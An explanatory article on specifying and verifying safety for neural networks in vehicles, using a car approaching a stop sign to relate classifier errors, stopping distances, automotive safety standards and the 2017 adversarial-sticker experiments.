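# Safety specifications for neural networks in collision avoidance: the stop sign and the bad state

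## What a safety specification says

A safety specification is a precise statement of the situations that a system must never get into, such as a car being in an intersection that another vehicle already occupies, or an aircraft being too close to another aircraft. Computer scientists have written such requirements for ordinary programs for about half a century, and they can often prove that a program meets them.

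Vehicles that steer or brake for themselves use neural networks for tasks such as finding a stop sign in a camera image or choosing which way to turn. Developers train a network by having a computer adjust the numbers inside it, sometimes millions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The finished network has no readable steps for an engineer to check, so it is important to specify how the network, or the vehicle around it, must behave. Verification means proving mathematically that the specification holds for every case it covers, while testing checks only the cases that somebody tried.

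### Networks and classifiers

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with a very small network. One node computes 2x + 1. The next node passes its input on if the input is positive and otherwise returns 0. Together they compute f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which gives 7 for x = 3 and 0 for x = −3. Practical networks contain far more of these operations, but they still do fixed arithmetic on numbers.

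When the input is an image, the numbers are the brightness values of its pixels. A greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A classifier is a network that returns one label from a fixed list. It computes a score for each label and usually picks the label with the highest score, so scores of 0.8 for "stop sign" and 0.2 for "speed limit" give "stop sign". (Networks in one well-known family for aircraft pick the label with the lowest score instead.) A car's camera system usually also needs a detector, a network that finds and labels the objects in a whole camera image.

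Because a basic classifier chooses the label with the top score, it always returns some label, even for a picture of random noise, and a small shift in the scores, from 0.51 against 0.49 to 0.49 against 0.51, changes the label.

### Why nobody can write down full correctness

The most natural requirement for a sign classifier would be that it recognises stop signs, but this is hard to write as a formula. Albarghouthi compares the problem with Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a program for computing factorials was correct. Mathematicians had already defined the factorial, so Turing only had to show that the program agreed with the definition. Computer scientists call this kind of agreement functional correctness.

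Stop signs can be faded, tilted or half hidden by a branch, and no one knows a condition on pixel values that is true of exactly the images that contain one. If engineers knew it, they could program it directly and skip the training. Instead, they pick particular properties that they can state, which never cover the full requirement. Someone who requires that a label stay the same when the brightness changes may also want it to stay the same under changes in contrast, rotation and white balance, and the list has no natural end. Albarghouthi is among those who think that specification is harder than verification.

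His textbook separates two of the properties people pick, robustness and safety. Robustness means that small changes to an input should not change the network's output. Safety means that a program should not reach a "bad state", and what counts as bad depends on the task. For a factory robot, a bad state might be moving faster than a set limit near workers, or being in a dangerous part of the plant.

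Robustness and avoiding bad states are very different kinds of requirement. One can check robustness by comparing a network's answers to two similar inputs, without knowing anything about roads or factories, or even which answer is right. For example, a classifier that labels every image "stop sign" is perfectly robust. To check whether a robot is in a bad state, one has to know where it is and how fast it is moving.

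In the textbook's road example, Albarghouthi writes that slight vandalism to a stop sign can cause an autonomous vehicle to miss the sign, "potentially causing an accident". Missing the sign is a failure of robustness, and the accident is a bad state. Whether the first leads to the second depends on the car's speed, its brakes, its other information about the intersection, and the other traffic.

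### Safety and liveness

The idea of a bad state is older than its use for neural networks. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) deals with programs that run several processes at once, whose steps can interleave in too many orders to test them all. It divides what must be proved about such a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Owicki and Lamport's *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (1982) restates safety as the requirement that the program never enter an unacceptable state.

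For a vehicle, a state is everything about the vehicle and its surroundings that matters at one moment, such as positions, speeds and signals. A run is the sequence of states that the vehicle passes through. Two requirements on a car's runs show the difference:

- Never enter the intersection while it is occupied.
- Eventually cross the intersection.

The first is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. A car that never moves satisfies the first. Because a system can meet safety specifications by doing nothing, engineers normally want a progress requirement as well.

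Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a property P as a set of infinite runs, namely the runs that it permits. Write σ for a run and σᵢ for its first i states. Then P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P,

there is an i such that, for every continuation β, the run σᵢβ is also outside P.

Every run that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. If a car enters an occupied intersection twelve seconds into a run, nothing it does afterward can undo that. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has at least one continuation β such that αβ is in P. For example, a car that must eventually cross might still do so in the next minute, however long it has waited. A finite recording of a drive can therefore prove that a car broke a safety property, but not a liveness property.

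Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Cross within two minutes" is a safety property because it has definitely been violated once two minutes pass without a crossing. Many everyday requirements combine the two classes. "Wait until the intersection is clear, then cross" combines a safety property (no crossing before it is clear) with a liveness property (a crossing eventually happens). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

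A single state does not always show whether a bad thing has happened. For example, a car must come to a full stop before it enters an intersection with a stop sign, but you can't tell from a snapshot of a car in the middle of the intersection whether it stopped first. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls the standard remedy, which is to add variables so that any safety property becomes a condition on single states. Here it is enough to add one yes-or-no variable that records whether the car has stopped for this sign. The car is then in a bad state if it is in the intersection and the variable is still "no", even when the road is empty and nobody is in danger.

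### Two ways to write the requirement

One way to write a safety specification uses sets of states. Start from every state in which the vehicle may begin, and collect every state that can follow, step after step. The result is the reachable set. The system is safe if the reachable set and the set of bad states have no member in common:

Reachable ∩ Bad = ∅

Computing the reachable set requires the closed loop, meaning the network, the vehicle and the surroundings together, where each output changes the next input. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives a recent example of this form of specification. A neural network controls the system, time advances in fixed steps up to a final step, and the user supplies the initial states, the permitted disturbances and a set of unsafe states for each step. The unsafe set can change between steps, which suits a road where other cars are also moving. The paper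 calls the requirement to stay out of these sets the "avoid" property and pairs it with a "reach" property, which requires every run to get to a goal set. Because the number of steps is fixed, the "reach" property has a deadline, which makes it a safety property too under Alpern and Schneider's definition.

Computing the reachable set exactly is rarely feasible with a network in the loop, so tools generally compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set includes no bad states, the proof is complete. If it includes some, the system may still be safe, because it may be unable to reach those states. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, notes that the approximation errors compound from step to step, which limits such tools to a finite stretch of time.

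The other form describes a single use of the network:

{ precondition } r ← f(x) { postcondition }

The precondition is a condition on the input x, and the postcondition is a condition on the result r. The whole line means that for every x that satisfies the precondition, the result satisfies the postcondition. An input that satisfies the precondition and breaks the postcondition is a counterexample. Albarghouthi gives a one-line case, with simple addition in place of a network:

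{ x ≤ 0.1 } r ← x + 1 { r ≤ 1 }

The claim is false because the input x = 0.1 meets the precondition but gives 1.1, which is greater than 1. One such input is enough, even though infinitely many others, such as x = −5, satisfy the postcondition. We could make the claim true without changing the program, either by narrowing the precondition to x ≤ 0 or by relaxing the postcondition to r ≤ 1.1. When someone says they have verified a network, the precondition is worth checking first.

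*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) expresses the task as deciding whether P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)) holds for every input x. A verification tool either finds a counterexample or shows that there is none. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a proof has to cover every input. The general problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method is fast in all cases.

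Preconditions for images are also hard to write, because "x is a picture of a stop sign" is no easier to specify than the requirement "recognises stop signs". According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the usual workaround is to take the pictures that developers already have and draw a small region around each one. The resulting property, local robustness, holds when a network gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of one chosen input.

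### The network and the whole vehicle

The second form describes a network-level property, a requirement on the network's outputs alone, with no mention of time, the road or the vehicle. A system-level property is a requirement on what the whole vehicle does in its surroundings. The two are easy to confuse. One of Albarghouthi's examples of safety is that an aircraft's network should decide to turn right if another aircraft approaches from the left. This is a rule about outputs that doesn't mention a bad state, although engineers expect it to help prevent one, a collision.

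Getting from one kind of property to the other takes a separate argument, and Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give an example small enough to follow in full. A car drives along a straight road while a cross-wind pushes it sideways. At each step the network receives two sensor readings of the car's sideways position, the current one x₀ and the previous one x₁, and returns a change r in the car's sideways velocity. The system-level property is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The network-level property is

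{ |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25 } r ← f(x₀, x₁) { |r + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25 }

So r has to lie within 1.25 of x₁ − 2x₀. Suppose the readings are 0.5 and then 1, so the car is drifting away from the centre. Then x₁ − 2x₀ is −1.5, and the network may return anything between −2.75 and −0.25, all of which push the car back.

That condition is enough to keep the car within 3 units of the centre if it starts there at rest and in still air. In the model, the car's next position is its current position plus its velocity plus the wind speed. Substituting the condition on r into that sum cancels the positions and leaves the network's leeway (less than 1.25), the error in the older reading (at most 0.25), twice the error in the newer reading (at most 0.5) and the next change in the wind (at most 1). These add up to less than 3, so the car stays within 3 units of the centre. Its sensor readings then stay within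 3.25, which satisfies the precondition again, so the same argument applies at every later step.

Daggitt and colleagues write the general pattern as two claims:

ψ(N) and, for every f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

Here N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it, W is a model of the physical world, ψ is the network-level property and Φ is the system-level one. A network verifier can prove the left-hand claim. The right-hand claim is about cars, wind and software, and people prove it with other tools that don't look inside the network. Neither claim is enough alone. *Vancomycert* points out that tools that check a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time.

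The network-level property is sufficient for safety under the stated assumptions, but it may well be stricter than necessary. If the wind changes by 3 in one step, the car may still leave the road even though the network meets its requirement, because the proof assumed smaller changes in wind. A network that breaks the bound once, while the car is near the centre and the wind is light, may do no harm.

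The cross-wind example is also unusually simple because the network's inputs are positions, the same quantities the engineers use to define the road. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the distance between the quantities that people reason about and the raw numbers that a network receives. For the car in the wind, this gap is a sensor error of at most 0.25. For a car that reads a stop sign through a camera, a comparable proof would need a formula that calculates the value of every pixel from the sign, the light and the car's position.

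## From a wrong label to a collision: one car approaching a stop sign

Nobody has a formula for the pixels a stop sign produces in an image, but the steps after the label are simple enough to calculate by hand. In this invented example, a car is driving at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) towards a junction where it has a stop sign and the cross road has none. A camera photographs the road ahead, a network labels the sign, and planning software uses the label to decide whether to brake. All the distances for this car are calculated, not measured.

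Its state consists of the distance d to the stop line, the speed v, whether cross traffic is present, and the label that the software currently stores for the sign, along with the yes-or-no variable from the previous section that records whether the car has stopped. The network influences only the label.

A wrong label leads to a collision only if the software still stores it when the car has to start braking and nothing else, such as a map, makes the car brake. Another vehicle must also reach the same part of the intersection at the same time, and both vehicles must fail to brake or swerve in time.

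### Three candidates for the bad state

There are at least three reasonable choices of bad state for this car.

**Crossing the line without having stopped** is the bad state closest to traffic law. Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code requires drivers to stop behind the line at a junction with a stop sign and a solid white line. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) translates the rule into temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold always or until something else happens. It requires a vehicle facing a stop sign to stop at the junction until there is a safe gap. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) proposes checking a similar property, that a driving program first stops and then proceeds when the gap is large enough. Without the safe-gap condition, a car could stop,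 wait a second and pull out in front of a van while still meeting the specification.

**Being in the intersection together with another vehicle** covers the van and near misses. It doesn't cover a car that runs the sign at 30 mph on an empty road, even though the same car would have done the same thing in traffic. It is also too strict if taken literally, because two cars turning right from opposite directions can share an intersection without their paths meeting. A usable version would have to mention conflicting paths.

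One definition of the bad state is **contact**, which people most want to avoid. It includes crashes outside the intersection but leaves out near misses. No car can guarantee on its own that it will avoid contact, because another driver may hit it while it is stopped correctly at the line. Any proof that contact never happens therefore needs assumptions about how everyone else drives.

Four possible runs show how far the candidates differ:

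| What happens | Crosses without stopping | Shares the intersection | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car runs the sign on an empty road | Yes | No | No |
| The car runs the sign and a crossing driver just misses it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The car stops, then pulls out and a van swerves around it | No | Yes | No |
| The car brakes for a sign that isn't there and the driver behind hits it | No | No | Yes |

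The first candidate is the easiest to calculate with because it depends only on the car's own movement.

### The last distance at which the label must be right

After the network gets the label right, the car keeps its speed for a short delay t while the software processes the image and the brakes engage. It then slows at a constant rate a. The distance it needs is

D = v × t + v² / (2a)

With an assumed delay of 0.5 s, this gives:

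| Speed | Deceleration | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 3 m/s² | 6.7 m | 29.9 m | about 37 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 7 m/s² | 6.7 m | 12.8 m | about 20 m |
| 20 mph (8.9 m/s) | 3 m/s² | 4.5 m | 13.3 m | about 18 m |

Road engineers add the same two distances when they decide how far ahead a driver must be able to see. According to the Texas Department of Transportation's design guide *Stopping Sight Distance*, about 90% of drivers brake harder than 11.2 ft/s² (3.4 m/s²), a rate that still lets them steer on a wet road. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Elements of Design* lists the same value. So 3 m/s² is slightly gentler than the rate engineers design for. The 7 m/s² figure is an assumption about an emergency stop on a dry road.

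The half-second delay is shorter than a normal driver's reaction time, which FHWA puts at about 0.75 to 1.5 s. For road design, FHWA uses 2.5 s. A driver who takes 2.5 s and then brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs about 60 m to stop from 30 mph.

Suppose the network first labels the sign correctly 25 m from the line. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², it crosses the line at about 19 mph and stops nearly 12 m beyond it, quite possibly in the path of the cross traffic. If it brakes at 7 m/s², it stops about 5 m short of the line. When the first correct label comes between 37 m and 20 m from the line, the car has to brake hard to stop in time. Below 20 m, it can no longer avoid the bad state.

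### From the bad state back to the classifier

The car must therefore avoid more than the bad state itself. A car 10 m from the line at 30 mph hasn't broken any rule yet, but it will, whatever the software does. To keep the car out of all such states, the software must start braking while d is at least D, and only the label triggers braking. So by distance D, the software must have stored "stop" for any stop sign that applies to the car, and it must keep that label until the car has stopped.

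The second half of the requirement matters because a car that brakes at exactly the rate needed to stop at the line has no distance to spare. If the label changes while the car is travelling at 8 m/s and the brakes release for half a second, the car stops 4 m past the line.

Local robustness isn't enough to meet this requirement, because a stable label can still be wrong. But the network may mislabel the sign any number of times while the car is still far away. At ten images per second, the car covers 1.3 m between images. If the sign becomes legible at 60 m, the network labels about 17 images before the car reaches the 37 m mark. One correct label could be enough if the software stores it, but software that acts on a single image will also stop the car more often for signs that aren't there.

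Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) worked through a similar derivation for pedestrians in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Its radar estimates the time left before a collision with an object ahead, and its neural network decides from a camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. The network must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision falls below 4 s, a threshold the team checked by calculating braking distances. With the 0.5 s delay and 3 m/s² used above, 4 s is enough to stop for a stationary pedestrian at speeds up to 21 m/s (76 km/h), which is above SMIRK's limit of 70 km/h.

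Borg and colleagues also require that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images taken at ten per second, the network miss a pedestrian within 80 m in at most one image. For a stop sign, too, a limit on the share of wrong images isn't enough, because errors in one approach tend to have a common cause. Low sun, a branch, or stickers like those in a well-known experiment can spoil every image of the same sign. If the network got 7% of images wrong at random, 17 errors in a row would practically never happen, but a common cause can produce them.

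### When a wrong label does no harm

Whether an error is harmless depends on the choice of bad state. If there is no cross traffic, a car that runs the stop sign doesn't hit another car or share the intersection with one, but it still crosses the line without stopping.

An error that the network corrects before distance D is harmless under all three definitions, provided that the car hasn't yet reacted to the wrong label. The same is true if the software has the sign on a map and brakes for it whatever the camera shows. Some production cars also keep detected signs in memory, which complicates experiments on those cars. A map can be out of date, so relying on it replaces one possible error with another that is probably less frequent and has different causes. Using a map helps most when the map and the network rarely fail at the same junction.

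The car may also detect a crossing van and brake for it, even though it has misread the sign. Braking would prevent a collision but might leave the car stopped beyond the line.

### Which wrong label, and what a false stop costs

A stop sign read as "yield" is usually a smaller problem than one read as "speed limit 45". Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff's *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* assigns priority numbers to German signs, and the vehicle with the higher number has the right of way. A stop sign gives a vehicle priority 1, a yield sign 2, and the absence of any priority sign 3. A car that reads "yield" treats its priority as 2 instead of 1, so it still has to give way to traffic on a cross road without a priority sign. If the way is clear, it rolls over the line without stopping, which breaks the first specification but not necessarily the others.

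A car that reads the stop sign as "speed limit 45" finds no priority sign, so it raises its own priority to 3, the same as that of an unsigned cross road. Under the German rules, it must still let traffic from the right go first, but its software would assume that traffic from the left has to wait.

The wrong label may also cause the car to speed up, so a correct label has to arrive earlier. If the car accelerates from 30 mph at 2 m/s², starting 60 m from the line, it is doing about 36 mph at 40 m and needs about 51 m to stop when braking at 3 m/s². A correct label at 40 m is then too late, though it would have come in time if the car had stayed at 30 mph.

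However, misreading "stop" as "yield" is not always a minor error. Maierhofer and colleagues assume the vehicle has an unobstructed view of the intersection, but where a wall hides the cross road, a car that only plans to yield may be going too fast to stop when a van appears.

Robustness tests rarely make these distinctions. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers on 43 types of German traffic sign. They scored each network by the share of images it labelled correctly under every tested change of a given kind. Mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign counts the same as mistaking it for a speed limit, regardless of how far the car would be from the sign when the error occurred. The score is useful for comparing networks, but two networks with equal scores could pose very different risks at a junction.

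The opposite error, labelling something else as a stop sign, breaks neither of the first two specifications. A network that labelled every image "stop sign" would fully meet the requirement on the classifier, but the car would keep stopping where drivers behind it expect it to continue. If the car brakes at 7 m/s² from 30 mph, a following driver who takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard must start at least 20 m behind to avoid hitting it. A false stop can therefore cause a collision, so a specification meant to prevent injuries must limit both errors.

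Borg and colleagues require SMIRK to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" rules out missed pedestrians, and the "only if" rules out what they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as very high in severity but also high in controllability, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as somewhat less severe, though possibly fatal, and very low in controllability, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. These ratings assume a driver. Without one, a missed pedestrian is no longer easy to control, and the case for treating misses as the worse error becomes much stronger.

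### Hazard analysis under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Ratings of this kind come from hazard analysis, the car industry's standard method. Engineers list what the vehicle could do wrong, combine each item with a driving situation, and rate the result. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights failing on a winding country road in the dark. The ratings cover the severity of possible injuries, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether somebody can still prevent the injury). Engineers use the ratings to set safety goals for the vehicle, and then requirements for its parts.

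ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera connection. Its part on hazard analysis, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2018), explicitly excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. A neural network classifier can misread a sign while every component works as built, so ISO 26262 doesn't cover that error. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) does, because it covers "functional insufficiencies", meaning incomplete specifications and technology that isn't good enough for the situation.

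ISO 21448 has a vocabulary for the chain from label to collision. For the invented car, it might go like this:

1. Low sun shines on the stop sign (the triggering condition).
2. The classifier is unreliable in low sun (the functional insufficiency).
3. It returns "speed limit 45" (an output insufficiency).
4. The car doesn't brake (hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level).
5. A van is crossing, and nobody gains control of the situation in time (harm).

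ISO treats the van as a contributing factor to the harm but not its source. This fits the first candidate bad state, under which the car has failed before anyone knows whether the road is empty.

The standard also distinguishes an insufficiency that leads to hazardous behaviour directly from one that does so only together with insufficiencies elsewhere. If the camera is the car's only source of information about signs, a misread stop sign is enough to make the car drive through the junction without stopping. If the software also has a map, the map has to fail too. How robust the classifier needs to be therefore depends on whether the car has another source of information about signs.

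ISO's examples include both kinds of error. In one, someone uses a highway driving function in a town, and the car fails to detect and react to a stop sign. In another, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

ISO 21448 aims for the absence of "unreasonable risk", where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Developers might, for example, use traffic statistics to set an acceptable accident rate per kilometre, then test whether the vehicle meets it. This is a weaker demand than a safety property, which a single bad run violates, but it is more realistic for a camera network because nobody can list all the possible inputs. However, engineers can tell very little from an acceptable accident rate about what the classifier must do with a particular image 37 m from a stop line. They have to derive the classifier's requirements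 themselves, as Borg and colleagues did.

Deliberate attacks are outside ISO 21448, which refers readers to the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 21448 therefore covers a sign that is hard to read because of dirt or weather, but not stickers designed to fool the network, even if both result in the same wrong label and the car running the stop sign. ISO currently lists ISO 21448 as a standard to be revised.

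### The critical area and its missing ghosts

Another approach is to write the safety specification directly in terms of the space around the car. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) does this for PIXOR, a detector that finds other vehicles in lidar data (laser distance measurements). PIXOR divides the ground into small squares and predicts whether each contains a vehicle, along with a rectangle showing the vehicle's position, size and direction.

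Cheng's specification defines a critical area near the car, where a missed object could immediately be dangerous. Inside this area, the detector must find every vehicle and place its rectangle within a fixed tolerance. Outside it, the detector should perform reasonably well, but the specification sets no hard limits.

The tolerance matters to the car's planning software, which usually keeps a buffer around each rectangle. If the real vehicle sticks out beyond the buffer, the car can hit it while following a path that the software has marked as clear. Cheng proves how much a rectangle must be enlarged to guarantee that it contains the vehicle. For example, if the predicted centre may be off by 0.3 m in one direction and 0.4 m in the other, the enlargement must exceed √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 m for the position error alone, and errors in angle and size add to this. If training has brought the error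 measure down to zero, the guarantee applies to the labelled training examples and to inputs that produce nearly the same values in the network's later layers, but not to every vehicle on the road.

Cheng notes that the right size for the critical area depends on things like the car's maximum braking force. His trial used an area reaching 30 m ahead and 15 m to each side. By the stopping-distance formula, 30 m is enough to stop for a stationary object from 27 mph at 3 m/s², or from about 39 mph at 7 m/s². But the area would be too narrow for our junction. When the car is 20 m from the line at 30 mph, a van crossing at the same speed and due to meet it there is also about 20 m away to the side, outside the critical area. By the time the van enters the area, the car can no longer stop in time. Cheng offers the specification as a sample, so this doesn't count against the method, but anyone who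 uses it would have to calculate the area from the speeds of both vehicles.

Under the specification, only missed objects count as a safety matter. Cheng treats ghost objects, which the detector reports although nothing is there, as a performance issue. He explains in a footnote that this applies to automation at level 3 and above, where the system drives and watches the road itself. For driver assistance, such as emergency braking, he accepts that ghosts are the critical error, because they may cause a rear collision, while the driver can make up for a missed object.

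As the footnote points out, misses are more serious at level 3 and above because no driver is watching the road, but that is no reason to take ghosts less seriously. A car that brakes unexpectedly for a ghost can be hit by a driver following too closely, whatever its automation level. A highly automated car might reduce the danger by tracking the traffic behind it and braking gently for doubtful objects, but Cheng's specification doesn't require this. A detector could fill the critical area with imaginary vehicles and still comply, as long as it also drew correct rectangles around the real ones.

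His training method is stricter than his specification because it also penalises ghosts. For a square with no vehicle in it, the error measure reaches zero only if the predicted probability of a vehicle stays below the detection threshold. The processing step after the network, however, can enlarge the vehicles it detects. PIXOR often predicts several overlapping rectangles for one vehicle, and Cheng's algorithm draws a single rectangle around them all instead of keeping the most probable one. In his trial, this could make a vehicle appear up to 60% wider and 30% longer. The larger rectangle makes the car less likely to clip a real vehicle, but it can also make a clear gap look blocked, and then the car brakes for empty road.

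## The stop sign with stickers

Researchers who argue that neural networks need to be robust often use the example of a car that misreads a stop sign. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes this as perhaps the most common motivating scenario in papers on defending networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered on purpose so that a network gets them wrong. The best-known evidence for the scenario is a 2017 experiment with stickers on a real stop sign.

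### Stop signs before the stickers

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues used the stop sign example before the sticker experiment, in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). They describe a self-driving car in which a classifier returns a label such as "speed limit" or "stop sign" and a controller acts on it. They call a network "safe" for an image if its label stays the same under a chosen family of changes, which might represent scratches, weather or a different camera angle. This is local robustness, so a network that gives a stop sign the same wrong label under all these changes still counts as safe for that image.

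Their software searched for harmful changes to pictures of German traffic signs, each shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The network had recognised one stop sign with a confidence of 1.0. In about 20 minutes, the software found a change that made the network classify it as a speed limit of 30 with a confidence of 0.79. Finding a change that made the network classify a speed limit of 80 as 30 took seconds. But these changes were made only to image files, and someone at a junction can't edit the pixels in a passing car's computer.

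Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested whether such changes still work on printed signs. They agreed that misreading a stop sign as a minimum speed limit "could lead to fatal car accidents". They altered photographs of stop signs using three existing methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Then they ran YOLO, a detector fast enough for live video, on the new photographs. With one method, YOLO detected the altered signs 45% as often as unaltered prints at 0.5 m, but 96% as often at 1.5 m.

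The team also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windshield. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. Lu and colleagues concluded that an alteration works only from certain distances, so a car that takes a majority vote over recent frames would still recognise the sign. However, none of the three methods was designed to produce alterations that work from several distances, and the team left open whether such alterations are possible.

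### The 2017 experiment

Later the same month, a second team reported making one. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes using a computer to search for a single alteration to the sign's surface that would make a classifier return a wrong label of the team's choice from many distances and angles. For most of the tests, the chosen label was "Speed Limit 45".

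The team tried three designs on stop signs. The first was a poster that covered the whole sign and looked like a slightly faded stop sign. The second was a set of stickers that looked like graffiti, with the words "love" and "hate". The third was a set of black and white stickers that looked like abstract art. Passers-by could see all three, but the team expected them to take the designs for ordinary vandalism and ignore them.

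The researchers built two classifiers themselves. They trained the first on the 17 most common signs in a set of US traffic signs, and it labelled 91% of the test images correctly. They trained the second on German signs, with US stop signs in place of the German ones, and it reached 95.7% accuracy. It also recognised 99.4% of the team's own 181 photographs of stop signs.

In the laboratory, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. They used five angles at 5 feet, and only head-on views from 25 feet outwards. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the chosen label and recognised a clean sign from the same position. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a smartphone on a car and drove towards the sign along a straight road at 0 to 20 mph. They began filming about 250 feet away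 and classified every tenth frame.

| Classifier | Design | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (US signs) | Poster | 100% | 100% |
| First (US signs) | Graffiti stickers | 66.67% | No test |
| First (US signs) | Art stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| Second (mostly German signs) | Art stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

The first classifier recognised the clean stop sign from every position in the laboratory and in every drive-by frame.

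The graffiti stickers worked from 10 of the 15 positions, which gives the rate of 66.67%. All five failures were at 5 or 10 feet, where the classifier returned "stop" four times and "yield" once. The second classifier returned the label chosen for it, "Speed Limit 80", from all but three positions. In those three, it returned "stop" at 10 and 15 feet and "keep right" at 5 feet. From 20 feet or more, neither classifier labeled any of the altered stop signs "stop".

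### Forty feet and the stopping distance

Forty feet is about 12 m. The car in the previous section, travelling at 30 mph, needed a correct label 37 m from the line to brake gently and 20 m to brake hard. If the sign stands at the line, every laboratory position was too close for that car to stop in time. With the same half-second delay, a car travelling at about 16 mph can stop within 12 m by braking at 3 m/s², and a car travelling at about 22 mph can do so by braking at 7 m/s². Above those speeds, a car that hasn't recognised the sign by 12 m will cross the line even if the classifier then labels it correctly.

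The laboratory results matter more for a car already braking for the sign, because its network must keep labeling the sign correctly until the car stops. A car braking at 3 m/s² is still going about 19 mph when it is 12 m from the sign. But we can't tell from the results whether the network would have labeled the sign correctly early enough.

The graffiti stickers' failures to fool the network at 5 and 10 feet would have been little help to a car, because a car 10 feet from the line can stop gently only if it is going about 7 mph or slower.

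The drive-by tests began at 76 m, so they covered the distances that matter most. Eykholt and colleagues report only an overall rate for each test, not rates by distance. A rate of 84.8% would fit 28 frames out of 33, for example. If the other five frames showed a correct label around 50 m from the sign, a car that stores any "stop" label could have stopped comfortably. If they came in the last 10 m, the car would have run the sign. Some of the five may instead have had another wrong label, because the rate counts only "Speed Limit 45".

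Eykholt and colleagues expected a real car to take a majority vote over several frames. The wrong label would win such a vote almost everywhere if the correct labels were scattered through the approach, but if they came in a row, the car might have got the right answer for a second or two. The overall rate is also hard to interpret because the camera filmed at regular intervals while the car's speed varied, so stretches the car covered slowly contributed more frames.

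### What the experiment left out

The classifiers did not have to locate the sign, because someone had cropped each image by hand so that the sign always filled it in the same way. The team later repeated the art sticker test with roughly random crops that contained at least most of the sign. The first classifier then returned the chosen label in 70% of cases and any wrong label in 90%. For the second classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%. Careful cropping had made the attack look more precise than it was.

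The attackers also knew everything about the networks, including the values set by training. Eykholt and colleagues argued that a real attacker could get a close copy by reverse-engineering a car's system. They didn't test an attacker without that knowledge.

And no car acted on any label. A person drove, a phone recorded video, and the classifiers worked on frames from the recording. The experiment could therefore show a wrong label but none of the bad states a wrong label might lead to. (Other researchers later put altered signs in front of production cars.)

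The team compared the stickered sign with a clean one, not with one that carried ordinary graffiti. Random stickers of the same size might also have caused some errors, but they would very probably not have produced, from all 15 positions, the label the team had chosen in advance.

### Does it work on a detector?

Lu and his colleagues replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's pictures and videos. Both detectors found the stop sign in every published picture, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as the clean ones.

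Lu and colleagues thought the original result was largely due to the cropping. A detector has to find the sign first, and the boxes it draws are seldom exact, so the pattern's position and size vary. The detector also works with more pixels than the classifiers' 32 × 32 images and can use the sign's surroundings. They added that an attack on a sign classifier is of little interest in itself because no application supplies neatly cropped signs.

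This is a good objection to treating the sticker experiment as a test of a car's vision system. But the sticker team had computed their patterns for two classifiers, so the test on YOLO and Faster R-CNN showed only that those patterns didn't work on these two detectors. Someone might still design stickers that fool a detector, and Lu and colleagues were careful not to claim otherwise.

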